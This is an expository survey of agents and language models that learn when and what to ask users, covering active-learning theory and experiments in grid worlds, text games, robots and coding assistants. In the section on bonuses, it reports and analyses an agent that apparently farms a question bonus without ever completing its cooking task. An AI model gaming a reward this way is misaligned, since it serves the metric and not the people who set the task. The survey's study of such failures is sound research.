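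The real robot's hand was too big to place two cylinders right next to each other, so the robot repeatedly tried to set up almost the same question and failed. The robot learned the meaning of a word, but it didn't learn when a question is worth asking, because a programmed rule selected the arrangements and the robot asked about every one.

### Learning which questions to ask about a verb

She and Chai (2017), in *Interactive Learning of Grounded Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication*, used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated robot when to ask questions and what to ask. The robot represents a verb's meaning as the state the action should bring about. For example, "boil the water" means that the water ends up hot. If the robot doesn't know a verb, it asks for a demonstration and compares the world before and after. But if the person puts the pot on a heat pad at the end,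 the robot can't tell from one demonstration whether this is part of boiling water, so it may ask.

The robot can also ask which object is the pot, whether a certain silver object is the pot, or whether the microwave door is open. A yes/no question usually carries a penalty of 1 if the answer is "yes" and 2 otherwise. An open question such as "Which is the cup?" carries a penalty of 6.5, because an earlier study found that people ask yes/no questions about 6.5 times as often as open ones. The 6.5 is somewhat arbitrary, since how often people ask a question doesn't directly measure how much trouble it is to answer. The robot receives a reward of 100 for success and a penalty of 2 for failure, so a yes/no question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by two or three percentage points.

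She and Chai used 200 examples to train the robot's policy for asking and another 600 to teach it verbs. They then tested it on 179 commands at four levels of sensor reliability. The scores below measure how closely the robot's planned changes matched the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Sensors | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.426 | 0.468 | 10% |
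| Fairly reliable | 0.273 | 0.431 | 58% |
| Less reliable | 0.168 | 0.411 | 145% |
| Random | 0.163 | 0.347 | 113% |

She and Chai report gains of 48 to 145 percent in the three settings with unreliable sensors, a range that includes a second measure, which compares sequences of actions. With perfect sensors the gains were 5 and 10 percent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the user correcting what the robot sees rather than explaining verbs. The robot could also ask questions while carrying out commands, so some answers may have helped it with the current scene without teaching it anything about a verb.

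Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of questions. With fairly reliable sensors, the learned policy scored 0.430, and a hand-written policy that kept asking yes/no questions until it had none left scored 0.404. The learned policy asked an average of 4.7 questions when learning a verb and 3.7 when carrying out a command, compared with 7.8 and 6.8 for the hand-written policy.

Like the block-building agent, this robot didn't have to learn how to interpret an answer. A "yes" to "Is that the pot?" set the probability that the object was the pot to 1, and a "no" set it to 0. But the robot could still choose what to do after each answer.

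### Asking about every new word

A robot can also follow a fixed rule for when to ask. In *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, Laird, Mohan and colleagues describe Rosie, a robot from 2012 that starts a conversation whenever it encounters a new word. If someone tells it to pick up the red block and it doesn't know "red", it asks for examples of red objects and learns which colours count as red. If someone tells it to "store the box in the pantry", it learns the whole task through conversation. Rosie can learn more than 40 games and puzzles and reuse what it learned in one task in later ones.

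Rosie's rule is reasonable because Rosie often can't follow an instruction that contains an unknown word, so the answer is usually worth the interruption. The rule fails when Rosie knows the word but the user means something different by it. If Rosie had learned "nice building" from the user who likes low buildings, it would not ask the user who likes towers what the phrase means. Rosie also can't represent uncertainty about what it sees, so its designers had to give it accurate sensors and stable surroundings. She and Chai's robot gained most from questions when its sensors were poor.

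An agent can ask a question because it is uncertain how to act, even when every word is familiar. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025), the agent asks an expert what to do in the state where its policy is most uncertain, up to a fixed number of questions. The expert can attach a condition to the answer. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the expert might advise moving up whenever oxygen is low. Because this condition leaves out the divers and everything else on the screen, one answer covers many states. An answer helps little, however, when the policy is uncertain because several actions are equally good.

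### Word meanings after language models

Language models have removed much of the need to teach an agent ordinary words one at a time, because they learn how people use words like "boil", "store" and "red" from large amounts of text before any user interaction. The assistant that M R and colleagues trained in 2026 starts from such a model, and it learns to ask for information missing from a request, not for the meaning of the words in it. But learning how words are generally used doesn't guarantee that a model will interpret a particular description correctly. In the bomb-defusing tests of Parekh and colleagues, also from 2026, language models often failed to detect ambiguity in a partner's description.

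Text also doesn't determine what a particular user means by "nice building". Nickles and Rettinger simulated two users who both used the phrase in an ordinary way but wanted opposite things. A language model wouldn't need special rules to ask "Do you want a tower?" and interpret the reply, but it would still have to ask, or build something and see whether the user liked it.

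## Does asking reduce the data a learner needs?

Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of the 36 cells of a six-by-six grid. An agent that tries the cells one by one, without asking the user, finds the target after 18.5 visits on average and 36 at worst.

Now suppose the agent can ask a truthful user yes/no questions about rows and columns. Asking whether the target is in the top three rows narrows it to three rows. The next question narrows it to one or two, and a third settles the row if necessary. The columns work the same way, so the agent finds the cell after at most six questions, and after 5.3 on average. No yes/no strategy can guarantee finding it in fewer than six, because five answers can distinguish only 2⁵ = 32 of the 36 cells.

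The advantage grows with the size of the grid. With a thousand rows and a thousand columns, 20 questions are always enough, while trying the cells takes about 500,000 visits on average. But the advantage depends on the kind of question. An agent that can only ask yes/no questions of the form "Is the target in this cell?" may need 35 of them on the small grid.

### A threshold on a line

Research on active learning studies learners that choose which examples to have labelled. Its standard problem is finding a threshold, such as the load at which a part breaks. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) uses this problem to compare an active learner with a passive one, which takes its examples as they come.

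The passive learner needs about 1/e labelled examples to reach an error rate of e, because only examples close to the threshold help to locate it. The learner that asks questions needs only about log(1/e) labels, because it can use binary search. It asks about the middle of the range, then about the middle of the half that must contain the threshold, and so on. For an error rate of one in a thousand, it needs about ten labels instead of about a thousand. Ten more questions reduce the error to one in a million, for which the passive learner would need about a million examples.

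Dasgupta's learner still collects about 1/e examples but leaves most of them unlabelled, so it needs fewer answers but just as much experience. It also assumes that a threshold exists and that every answer is correct.

### Asking about an example or about a whole rule

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gave names to the questions a learner might ask a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one example belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

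Angluin illustrates membership and equivalence queries with poker, where the learner must learn when one hand beats another. In a membership query, the learner presents two hands and asks whether the first one wins. In an equivalence query, it might propose that a hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can refute this with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. Kulick and colleagues' robot made membership queries when it arranged two objects and asked whether the word "on" applied.

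A learner can get much more information from a counterexample than from a "yes" or "no". In the 36-cell grid, the agent could propose that the target is in none of the cells. The teacher must refute this by naming the cell that contains the target, so one query solves the problem. More generally, Angluin shows that a learner with N candidate rules needs at most about log₂ N equivalence queries if it may propose any rule. It proposes the majority vote of the remaining candidates, and every counterexample eliminates at least half of them. If the learner may propose only the candidates, it can need N − 1 queries.

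Few users could reliably confirm that a whole rule is correct. Angluin doubts that even an expert could, and suggests testing the rule on random labelled examples instead. Membership queries can also be impractical when the learner has to invent the example, as in a system Angluin mentions that would have to generate realistic X-rays of possible tumours.

### When choosing examples gains little

Suppose the answer is "yes" only inside an interval whose ends the learner doesn't know. If the interval covers a tenth of the line, the learner needs about ten random questions to find a point inside it, and can then locate the ends with two binary searches. If the interval covers a thousandth of the line, finding the first point takes about a thousand questions, because a "no" rules out only one point and doesn't show where to look next.

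Dasgupta proves that for some targets of this kind every method needs about 1/e labels, as many as passive learning needs, while for others about log(1/e) are enough. The learner doesn't know in advance which kind of target it has. A support agent that looks for a rare fault by asking about one setting at a time has the same difficulty.

Sometimes the learner can avoid the difficulty by asking about examples outside its data. Suppose the data are points on a circle and a straight line separates the "yes" points from the "no" points. If the line cuts off only a small slice, a learner that can ask only about points on the circle has to search for that slice. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that about log(1/e) questions are enough if the learner may ask about any point in the plane.

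To see why, draw a square around the circle. A line that crosses the circle also crosses the square, with at least one corner on each side of the line. Asking about all four corners therefore gives at least one "yes" and one "no". The learner can then use binary search along two sides of the square to find where the line crosses them.

This freedom doesn't help with intervals, because no point outside an interval reveals where the interval is. Wang and Dughmi only conjecture which problems free choice makes easy. The grid is as hard as the interval when the agent can ask only about single cells, but questions about rows and columns make it easy because each one covers many cells. Relational questions have the same advantage in the maze game, where "Is the square above the circle?" covers every position in several rows.

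### Wrong answers and wrong assumptions

When some answers are wrong at random, the learner has to ask more questions, but it can still choose them in the same way. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if 10 percent of yes/no answers are wrong, an answer carries at most 0.531 bits of information instead of 1. Identifying one of 36 cells takes 5.17 bits, so an agent needs about ten questions on average to be nearly certain. This assumes that the mistakes are independent.

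A more serious problem arises when none of the learner's candidate rules is right. A learner that searches for a single breaking load will go wrong if the part also breaks at some low loads because of vibration. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning Through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) explains that the number of labels needed to come within e of the best candidate's error rate then grows as 1/e², whether or not the learner chooses its examples. This can happen with only two candidate rules, even when every label is correct.

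For years it was unclear whether choosing examples always helped in such cases. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes earlier guarantees for noisy labels as at best a constant-factor improvement, and gives conditions under which the improvement is much larger. In 2025 Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that choosing examples helps for every class of rules. The main term in the number of labels is the one for passive learning multiplied by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate, so the learner saves most when one of its candidates is nearly right. The number of labels still grows as 1/e², which is consistent with the result of Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy.

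### A learner that writes its own questions

In these theories the learner has a list of the possible rules. A neural network usually has no such list, so it needs another way to judge which question would teach it most. *Learning by Asking Questions* (Misra, Girshick and colleagues, 2017) proposed one for a network that answers questions about pictures.

Misra and colleagues used CLEVR, a collection of 70,000 computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with 700,000 questions and answers. A network normally trains on all of this data. Their learner got the pictures, 70,000 of the answered questions to start with, and a limited number of further answers, for which it had to write the questions itself. The simulated user was a program with a complete description of every picture.

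The learner has three modules. The proposal module takes a random picture and writes questions of randomly chosen types, such as questions about colour or number. A second network in this module discards questions that don't fit the picture, until 50 are left. The answering module, which is the network that the learner wants to improve, predicts an answer to each. The selection module then picks one question for the simulated user by giving each a score:

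h(q) = Σₐ v(a | q) × (s_now(a) − s_before(a)) ÷ s_now(a)

Here v(a | q) is the probability the network gives to answer a, and s(a) is its accuracy on questions whose answer is a. "Before" means 20 rounds earlier. A question scores highly if its likely answers are ones on which the network has recently improved.

Suppose a network gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and "blue" 0.3 as the answer to a colour question. Its accuracy has recently risen from 0.60 to 0.75 on "red" and from 0.72 to 0.80 on "blue". Divided by the new accuracies, these gains are 0.2 and 0.1, so the question's score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. A counting question for which 3 and 4 are equally likely answers scores zero if accuracy on both numbers has stayed at 0.30. The learner therefore asks about the colour, even though it is less certain about the number.

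Once the learner's accuracy on colours levels off, questions about colours lose their high scores. The learner moved from colours to sizes and shapes and then to counting, though no one gave it that order. It could get stuck, because the formula gives a score of zero to any topic on which the learner has not begun to improve. To avoid this, it picks one of the proposed questions at random 10 percent of the time.

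Some of the learner's questions had no answer. "What size is the purple cube?" makes no sense if the picture has no purple cube. The simulated user replied that such a question was invalid and indicated whether all the objects it mentioned were in the picture. The learner used these replies to train the network that discards bad questions, and the share of invalid questions fell from 25 to 5 percent. Much of the benefit of asking depended on not wasting requests. After 630,000 requests, accuracy was 78.2 percent with this network and 63.4 percent without it.

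### What the 40 percent saving includes

To compare the learner's questions with the standard ones, Misra and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch on each set. Both sets included the 70,000 starting examples. The accuracies below are for new questions of the standard kind.

| Further answers | Standard questions | Learner's questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 70,000 | 55.1% | 61.1% |
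| 210,000 | 65.6% | 72.8% |
| 350,000 | 72.4% | 78.0% |
| 630,000 | 77.2% | 79.1% |

With 350,000 of its own questions, the learner passed the accuracy the network reached on the full standard collection. Counting the starting examples, it used 420,000 examples instead of 700,000, the 40 percent saving the paper reports. Excluding the starting examples from both totals, the saving is 44 percent. Both percentages are approximate, because in another comparison with what appear to be the same settings, accuracy after 350,000 questions was 76.9 percent, just below the target.

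Misra and colleagues report a larger saving, 50 percent, on questions written by people. But a network trained on the whole standard collection answered only about half of those questions correctly, so the accuracy the learner reached with half the data was modest. The researchers note that people's questions have a different mix of answers from those in the standard collection. The learner may have done well because it spread its questions more evenly over the possible answers.

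The starting examples also matter more than their number suggests. When the learner started with 20,000 examples instead of 70,000, it reached only 76.2 percent after 630,000 requests and never quite matched training on the full standard collection. Misra and colleagues found that the learner could still write questions well with fewer starting examples, but the network that discards bad questions needed enough valid and invalid examples to work.

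Choosing questions with the formula worked substantially better than choosing them at random, while two methods that picked the questions for which the network's uncertainty was highest did worse than random. A likely reason is that uncertainty about a question can be high because the network can't yet learn from the answer.

The learner still needed 350,000 answers, even after a large reduction. At five seconds each, a person would take almost 500 hours to give them.

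### When the learner also has to act

Misra and colleagues note two differences between their problem and reinforcement learning. They evaluated only the final network, so the learner's performance during training didn't matter. The learner also learned from each answer immediately, whereas a reinforcement learning agent may receive the reward for a useful question many steps later.

An agent should often stop asking and act before it is certain. In the 36-cell grid, suppose a question and a visit each take one turn. With n cells left, visiting them one by one takes (n + 1)/2 turns on average. A question that halves the number of cells saves n/4 visits on average, so it saves turns overall only if more than four cells are left. An agent that asks until three cells remain and then visits them needs 5.7 turns on average, while one that asks until it knows the right cell needs 6.3. But if visiting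 a wrong cell ended the game, the agent should keep asking until it knows the right one.

The agent also has less choice about what to ask than Misra's learner, which has all 70,000 pictures available from the start. An agent in a maze or a conversation with a customer can usually ask only about its current situation, which its earlier actions helped determine, so it can't ask about difficult cases it never reaches.

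### Good questions and poor moves

Grand and colleagues tested language models on a version of the game *Battleship* that combines asking with acting. One player, the captain, looks for ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board. The captain can fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes/no questions of a partner who can see the ships.

To improve a model's questions, Grand and colleagues had it suggest up to ten at a time. A program checked each one against many boards that fitted what the captain knew, and chose the question whose answer would give the most information, usually one where "yes" and "no" were about equally likely. With Llama-4-Scout, a small model, the share of questions that could reveal nothing fell from 18.5 percent to 0.2 percent.

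With the better questions, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o each improved by less than 0.03 on a score from 0 to 1 for finding ships without wasting shots. The models got more information but did not use it to choose better shots. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, and it beat people in about 82 percent of matched games.

The program asked a question only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, reduced by 5 percent for the delay, was higher than the current chance. Without the program, the two weaker models used nearly all 15 questions, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later. GPT-5 scored 0.716 without help and gained little from letting the program choose its questions or shots, so stronger models may not need this help.

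Training can also teach a smaller model to ask better questions. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a program that tracks the probability of each possible answer to a puzzle and asks the most informative question. For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate a version of the program that asks random questions.

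| Task | Imitates random questions | Imitates informative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Works out three hidden circuits | 59% | 93% |
| Recommends the user's best film | 18% | 35% |
| Finds a secret word within three guesses | 71% | 92% |

In each task, both versions had the same limit on questions or guesses, so the informative questions made each answer more useful. Active-learning theory predicts this kind of gain, although training the model took thousands of practice games. The simulated users always answered by fixed rules, and each result comes from a single training run.

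The models in the table also learned to write down what they believed after each answer. Without this step, the model that imitated informative questions recommended the best film only 8.5 percent of the time. Giving it the program's own questions hardly helped, but applying the correct calculation to the answers it had already collected recovered much of the lost performance. As in *Battleship*, its main weakness was using the answers.

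The training also did not teach the model to ask good questions in general. When Li and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did no better than before training.

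## Why do some agents never learn to ask?

A reinforcement learning agent can act without asking, so it may stop asking questions before it has learned to benefit from the answers, whereas the learners in active-learning research do nothing except ask and so never have to discover that asking is useful.

### Why early questions look worthless

In the two-box game, guessing is worth 0.5 and a question costs 0.1. Suppose there are now N possible questions, only one of them is about the prize, and the agent picks one at random. After a useful answer it opens the right box with probability u, and after any other answer it guesses. Compared with guessing straight away, asking changes its expected reward by

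(u − 0.5) ÷ N − 0.1

For an untrained agent u is 0.5, so every question loses 0.1. If there is only one possible question, asking becomes worthwhile once u passes 0.6. With five possible questions, asking at random breaks even only if the agent uses useful answers perfectly. With more than five, asking at random always loses, so the agent also has to learn which question to ask. The agent can learn to choose questions and use the answers only by asking, but its losses while it learns train it to stop asking.

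Removing the penalty for asking doesn't solve the problem. With a thousand possible questions, a random one raises the expected reward by at most 0.0005, while luck moves the result of each game by 0.5 in either direction. The agent would have to ask in about a million games before the typical error in its average reward shrank to the size of the gain. The maze agent of Free and colleagues apparently also asked no questions for a while, but it had only 14 utterances to try and eventually learned to ask.

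Even an agent that understands the answers may get no credit for a good question. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *InfoPO* that an agent that asks the right question but then fails the task earns the same zero reward as one that learned nothing.

### A thousand questions and seven actions

Liu and colleagues studied this problem in two environments, each with a simulated user that answers questions. Q-BabyAI is a grid of rooms with four basic tasks. In Object in Box, the agent must find Mary's toy in one of two suitcases, and the game ends when it opens either one. In Danger, it must reach a green square without stepping on tiles of a dangerous colour, which changes from game to game. In Go to Favorite, it searches nine rooms for someone's favourite toy. In Open Door, it must find out which of three keys opens a door. The second environment, Q-TextWorld, is a text-based cooking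 game in which the agent must find one or two ingredients and sometimes chop, slice or dice them.

In Q-BabyAI, the agent builds each question from a function word such as "where's", an adjective and a noun. It has 2 function words, 22 adjectives and 24 nouns, which make 1,056 possible questions, compared with 7 physical actions. To find Mary's toy, the agent has to ask what the toy is and then where it is. If it picked two questions at random, they would be the right ones in the right order about once in 1.1 million tries.

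The simulated user looks up each question in a list of facts and replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing. The list also contains facts that don't help with the task, such as where Tim's toy is when the agent is looking for Mary's. Liu and colleagues compare this to a search engine, which returns results whether or not they are relevant to the person's goal.

### A notebook, fewer words and a bonus

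Liu and colleagues gave their agent three kinds of help. The first is a notebook that sorts replies into groups. One group starts with the task instruction, and a reply joins a group if it shares enough words with something already in it. If a reply fits several groups, the notebook merges those groups. The agent reads only the group that contains the instruction, which keeps out many irrelevant replies.

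The second is a restricted vocabulary, which lets the agent use only adjectives and nouns from that same group in its questions. The instruction "find Mary's toy" supplies one adjective, "Mary's", and one noun, "toy", so the agent can form only two questions at the start. If it then learns that the toy is a red ball, it has two adjectives and two nouns and can form eight questions, including where the red ball is.

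The third is a bonus of 0.1 for each reply that adds something new to the group. The first useful question therefore earns a reward before the agent has learned to open the right suitcase. Repeating the question earns nothing. In the formula above, the restricted vocabulary makes N much smaller and the bonus offsets the penalty for asking.

### What happened when the questions were simply added

Liu and colleagues compared this agent with one that did not ask questions and one that could ask them but had none of the help. The table gives their success rates.

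| Task | Non-asking agent | Plain asking agent | Agent with all three aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in Box | 50.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Danger | 68.3% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Go to Favorite | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Open Door | 99.7% | 85.3% | 100% |
| One ingredient | 75.1% | 73.5% | 85.1% |
| Two ingredients | 24.0% | 13.7% | 61.9% |
| One ingredient, cut | 24.6% | 22.9% | 43.5% |
| Two ingredients, cut | 0% | 0% | 0% |

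The plain asking agent could have learned where the toy was in every game by asking, but after millions of steps of training it still guessed, which succeeds 50 percent of the time with two suitcases. When Liu and colleagues examined its questions on harder tasks, they found that it had stopped asking. On Open Door and in the two-ingredient game, it did worse than the agent that could not ask, probably because it spent part of its training on useless questions.

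On the two grid tasks that an agent can solve by searching, the asking agent with all three aids finished faster than the non-asking agent. It averaged 16.8 steps on Go to Favorite, 44 percent fewer than the non-asking agent's 30.2. On Open Door it averaged 20.6 steps, compared with 26.2 for the non-asking agent and 36.8 for the plain asking agent.

The full design was far from perfect on the cutting task. There are three ways to cut an ingredient and a wrong cut ends the game, so an agent that finds the ingredient 75 percent of the time and guesses the cut should win 25 percent of games. The non-asking agent won 24.6 percent. By the same reasoning, the agent with all three aids should have won about 85 percent if it always learned the right cut, but it won about half that, and its results varied widely between training runs.

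### Which of the aids mattered

Liu and colleagues then removed the aids one at a time and tested the agent on five grid tasks. The average success rate was 99.8 percent with all the aids, 87.9 percent without the restricted vocabulary, 76.4 percent without the notebook and 74.1 percent without the bonus.

The results behind these averages differ sharply between tasks. Removing any one of the three aids brought the agent's success rate back to about 50 percent on Object in Box, but left it at 93 percent or higher on Danger. Danger requires only one useful question, which an agent can find by chance. Object in Box requires a chain of questions in which the first answer is useless without the second, and an agent is unlikely to find such a chain by chance.

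The aids weren't enough for longer tasks. When Liu and colleagues combined the basic tasks in pairs, the agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on five of the six. It never succeeded on the sixth, Danger with Open Door, although it had mastered both parts separately and needed to ask only two useful questions. On combinations of three or four tasks, its best success rate was 4.8 percent. Liu and colleagues blame the complexity of these tasks and the rarity of reward. An agent that knows what to ask still has to discover a long sequence of physical actions.

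The agent's skill at asking also carried over only partly. On two pairs of tasks that it hadn't practised together, it succeeded 22 and 36 percent of the time, compared with 90 and 100 percent after training on those pairs. It also asked more questions than on familiar tasks.

### When the bonus pays better than the task

In the hardest cooking game, the agent's reward rose during training although it never finished a dish. Liu and colleagues suspect it was asking unnecessary questions to collect the bonus. The text game mentions many objects, so there is nearly always a new fact to find.

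A bonus for asking questions can make an agent better off if it never cooks than if it asks only what it needs to and then finishes the dish. Suppose a game lasts at most 20 steps, finishing the dish earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that the bonus is 0.1 per question, as in the grid world, and that the game contains enough relevant facts for a new question at every step. An agent that asks the four necessary questions and then takes five actions to finish the dish has a return of about 0.77. One that asks a question at every step and never cooks has a return of about 0.88. The best plan is to ask 15 questions and finish the dish on the last step, for a return of about 0.93. This is only 0.05 more than never cooking, so the agent has little incentive to learn to cook.

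Rewarding the agent only for new and relevant facts is more careful than rewarding it for every question, as Free and colleagues did in one experiment. But relevance in the notebook depends on shared words, and a fact can share words with the recipe without helping the agent cook it.

### Questions in unfamiliar rooms

Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues (2022) avoided much of the exploration problem in *Ask Before You Act*. Their agent doesn't have to learn whether to ask, because it asks a yes/no question before every move and asking takes no extra time. Before the agent entered the grid, they trained the network that writes its questions on every grammatical question. During training, the agent received a reward of 0.2 for a question about an object that existed and a penalty of 0.2 for an ungrammatical one.

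Murphy and colleagues tested whether asking would help an agent in a new environment. The agent first learned to cross two small rooms to a green goal. They then moved it to four larger rooms, where it kept learning but no longer received a reward for good questions. A quick success gives a reward close to 1. In the small rooms, the agent that asked averaged 0.80 and the one that didn't averaged 0.74. In the larger rooms, their averages were 0.71 and 0.20.

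Most of this difference didn't depend on the answers, so it is weaker evidence for asking than it looks. When Murphy and colleagues replaced the answers in the new rooms with random ones, the asking agent still averaged 0.57, losing 0.15 of its 0.51 lead. The rest of the lead must come from something else, perhaps the additional network or the additional training signal from rewarded questions. The results also varied widely across the seven runs. Another version of the agent, which used a different method to combine answers with what it saw, averaged 0.50 with true answers and 0.26 with random ones. Its lead was smaller, but most of it came from the answers.

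The reward for questions also affected what the agent asked. Most of its questions were about the green goal, which is in every layout and so always a safe subject. Sometimes the agent asked whether the goal was to the south, was told yes, and turned south. At other times it seemed to ignore the answer.

### Do language models remove the obstacle?

An agent built on a language model can write a sensible question and understand the reply before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't have to search through a thousand mostly meaningless questions. Kong and colleagues note that a bonus for informative questions can't help if every attempt in training is useless, but that current models usually produce some useful attempts.

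A model may still ask at the wrong time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model as a shopping assistant that has to work out which item a customer means. A correct choice adds 1 to its score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. Without training or instructions to identify the item, the model averaged 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have averaged by never asking. It asked in 52 percent of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 74 percent of those that needed one. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. After training on examples of when to ask, it averaged 0.938. Further reinforcement learning can undo some of this improvement. In one of five runs with a common method, the model stopped asking second questions.

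Rewarding only correct answers may not be enough to get a model to ask questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) began with a model that never asked about ambiguous financial queries. After training for correct answers alone, the model asked about 8.7 percent of them. A reward for informative questions raised the rate to only 17 percent, because a model that rarely asks has few chances to earn the reward. Rewarding the model for asking whenever a query was labelled ambiguous raised the rate to 76 percent, and using both rewards raised it to 87 percent. The last two methods need someone to label the ambiguous queries first.

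### A robot that has to find the right cup

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters to control a robot in a simulated home. The user asks for "the cup", but there are several cups. The robot has to explore the home and can ask yes/no questions about an object's appearance, size or location. It chooses between asking and 116 physical skills, such as picking up an apple. The program lets the model produce only valid actions, much as the restricted vocabulary did for Liu and colleagues' agent.

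The table shows how the robot did in homes it had not seen before. The last column compares the number of questions it asked with the fewest it needed.

| Training | Success | Questions ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0 |
| Reward for steps toward the goal | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Reward for success, steps and useful questions | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| The same rewards, but no questions allowed | 33.7% | 0 |

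The first row is weak evidence about asking because its agent never succeeded. A program that picked a cup at random and carried it perfectly would succeed 37 percent of the time, so this agent hadn't learned to fetch anything. The second row is more informative. Its agent had learned to ask, but not usefully, since it asked almost four times as many questions as it needed and did about as well as the agent that couldn't ask.

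Ramrakhya and colleagues gave another language model a full description of each home and had it list the best sequences of questions in advance, so that they could reward useful questions. The useful questions in a task add a total of 1 to the reward, however many there are, and further questions add nothing. This removes the incentive to collect facts forever. The agent still asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, partly because of the other rewards. Each question beyond the minimum reduces the reward by 0.06, including a small penalty for time, while success adds 10. Before discounting, an extra question therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points.

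OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, needed no training to ask well when it didn't have to explore. It succeeded 96 percent of the time with a complete written description of the home and a few examples, but only 25 percent of the time when it had to find the objects through the robot's camera, without examples. Much of its difficulty was therefore in seeing and searching rather than in learning that questions are useful.

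### Coding agents

Programmers often leave details out of their requests that they could easily supply. In Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), *Asking What Matters*, hiding such details reduced a coding agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. The researchers avoided the problem of learning when to ask by having a separate 8-billion-parameter model ask questions before the coding began. They rewarded this model for relevant questions that a user could answer. The agent did as well with its questions as with GPT-5's, and the user had to answer an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

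Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a coding agent to find the parts of a program that a vague request referred to, and let it decide when to ask the user questions. Training on task success alone made the agent better at finding code but not at asking. Its task score rose from 38.6 to 56.8, while the share of sessions with good interaction fell slightly, from 43.7 to 42.5 percent. A session counted as good if the user could answer every question easily and the agent didn't hand over a wrong solution without asking. Adding rewards for how the agent treated the user raised the share of good sessions to 75.6 percent, with a similar task score of 56.3.

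These additional rewards are also hard to exploit by asking more questions, because the agent earns a single bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer and loses 0.1 or 0.5 for each one that isn't.

More recent models still make mistakes in deciding whether to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) tests coding agents built on GPT-5.5 and three other models. It reports that methods that leave this decision to the model often miss necessary questions. An earlier method has the model write several programs and asks about differences in their behavior, but it asks many unnecessary questions.

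## Which questions and answers should the protocol allow?

The protocol is the set of rules that fix which questions the agent may ask, which answers the user may give, and in what order. These rules, set before training starts, can make asking easy or hard to learn. Nickles and Rettinger made it easier by forcing their block-building agent to make a helpful move after a "yes". Liu and colleagues made it harder by letting their agent build three-part questions from lists of words, since most of the combinations were useless. The designer also has to choose between yes/no and open questions, decide how the user responds to a question that makes no sense, and set a limit or penalty for asking.

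### Three reasons to ask

A student who can't answer a teacher's question may not understand the wording, may not see which fact is relevant, or may not know the fact. *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) presents nine tasks based on these three difficulties. In each task, a simulated user (the teacher) asks the agent (the student) about films, for example which film Tom Hanks starred in. The agent is a neural network that reads facts from a film database. It can answer only with words from those facts or the conversation, which also contains five unrelated questions and answers as distractions.

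In Tasks 1 and 2, the teacher's question contains spelling mistakes that the student has never seen. The student can ask "What do you mean?" and get a correctly spelled version, or suggest a reading and ask whether it is right. In Tasks 3 and 4, the student has all the facts but struggles to use them. It can ask the teacher which fact is relevant or whether a particular one is.

In Tasks 5 to 9, Li and colleagues hid some of the facts. The student says it doesn't know and asks for the answer. The teacher gives it, moves on to unrelated questions, and later asks the original question again.

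The students first learned from ready-made conversations, so they didn't yet decide whether to ask. In some types of conversation the student always asked a question, and in others it never did. The table gives the share of correct final answers for the type of network that performed best on unfamiliar words.

| Task | Never asks | Asks only in training | Asks in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
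| 1. Misspelling, asks for a rewording | 0.754 | 0.640 | 0.889 |
| 2. Misspelling, suggests a reading | 0.742 | 0.643 | 0.807 |
| 3. Asks which fact is relevant | 0.883 | 0.716 | 0.985 |
| 4. Asks whether one fact is relevant | 0.888 | 0.852 | 0.987 |
| 5. Subject of the question missing | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.639 |
| 6. Answer missing | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.885 |
| 7. Type of relation missing | 0.241 | 0.143 | 0.893 |
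| 8. Linking fact missing | 0.339 | 0.154 | 0.884 |
| 9. All of these missing | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.908 |

Asking in both training and testing gave the best result in every row. This was almost inevitable in Tasks 6 and 9, because a student that can't ask has no way to name a film that is missing from its facts. A student that asks hears the answer, and then only has to pick it out from the unrelated conversation when the question comes up again. That student still got about one answer in nine wrong in Task 6.

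### Students that came to rely on questions

The students that practised with questions and then had to do without them came last on six tasks and tied for last on the other three. Li and colleagues compare them to someone who becomes dependent on a teacher's help and then struggles in a test.

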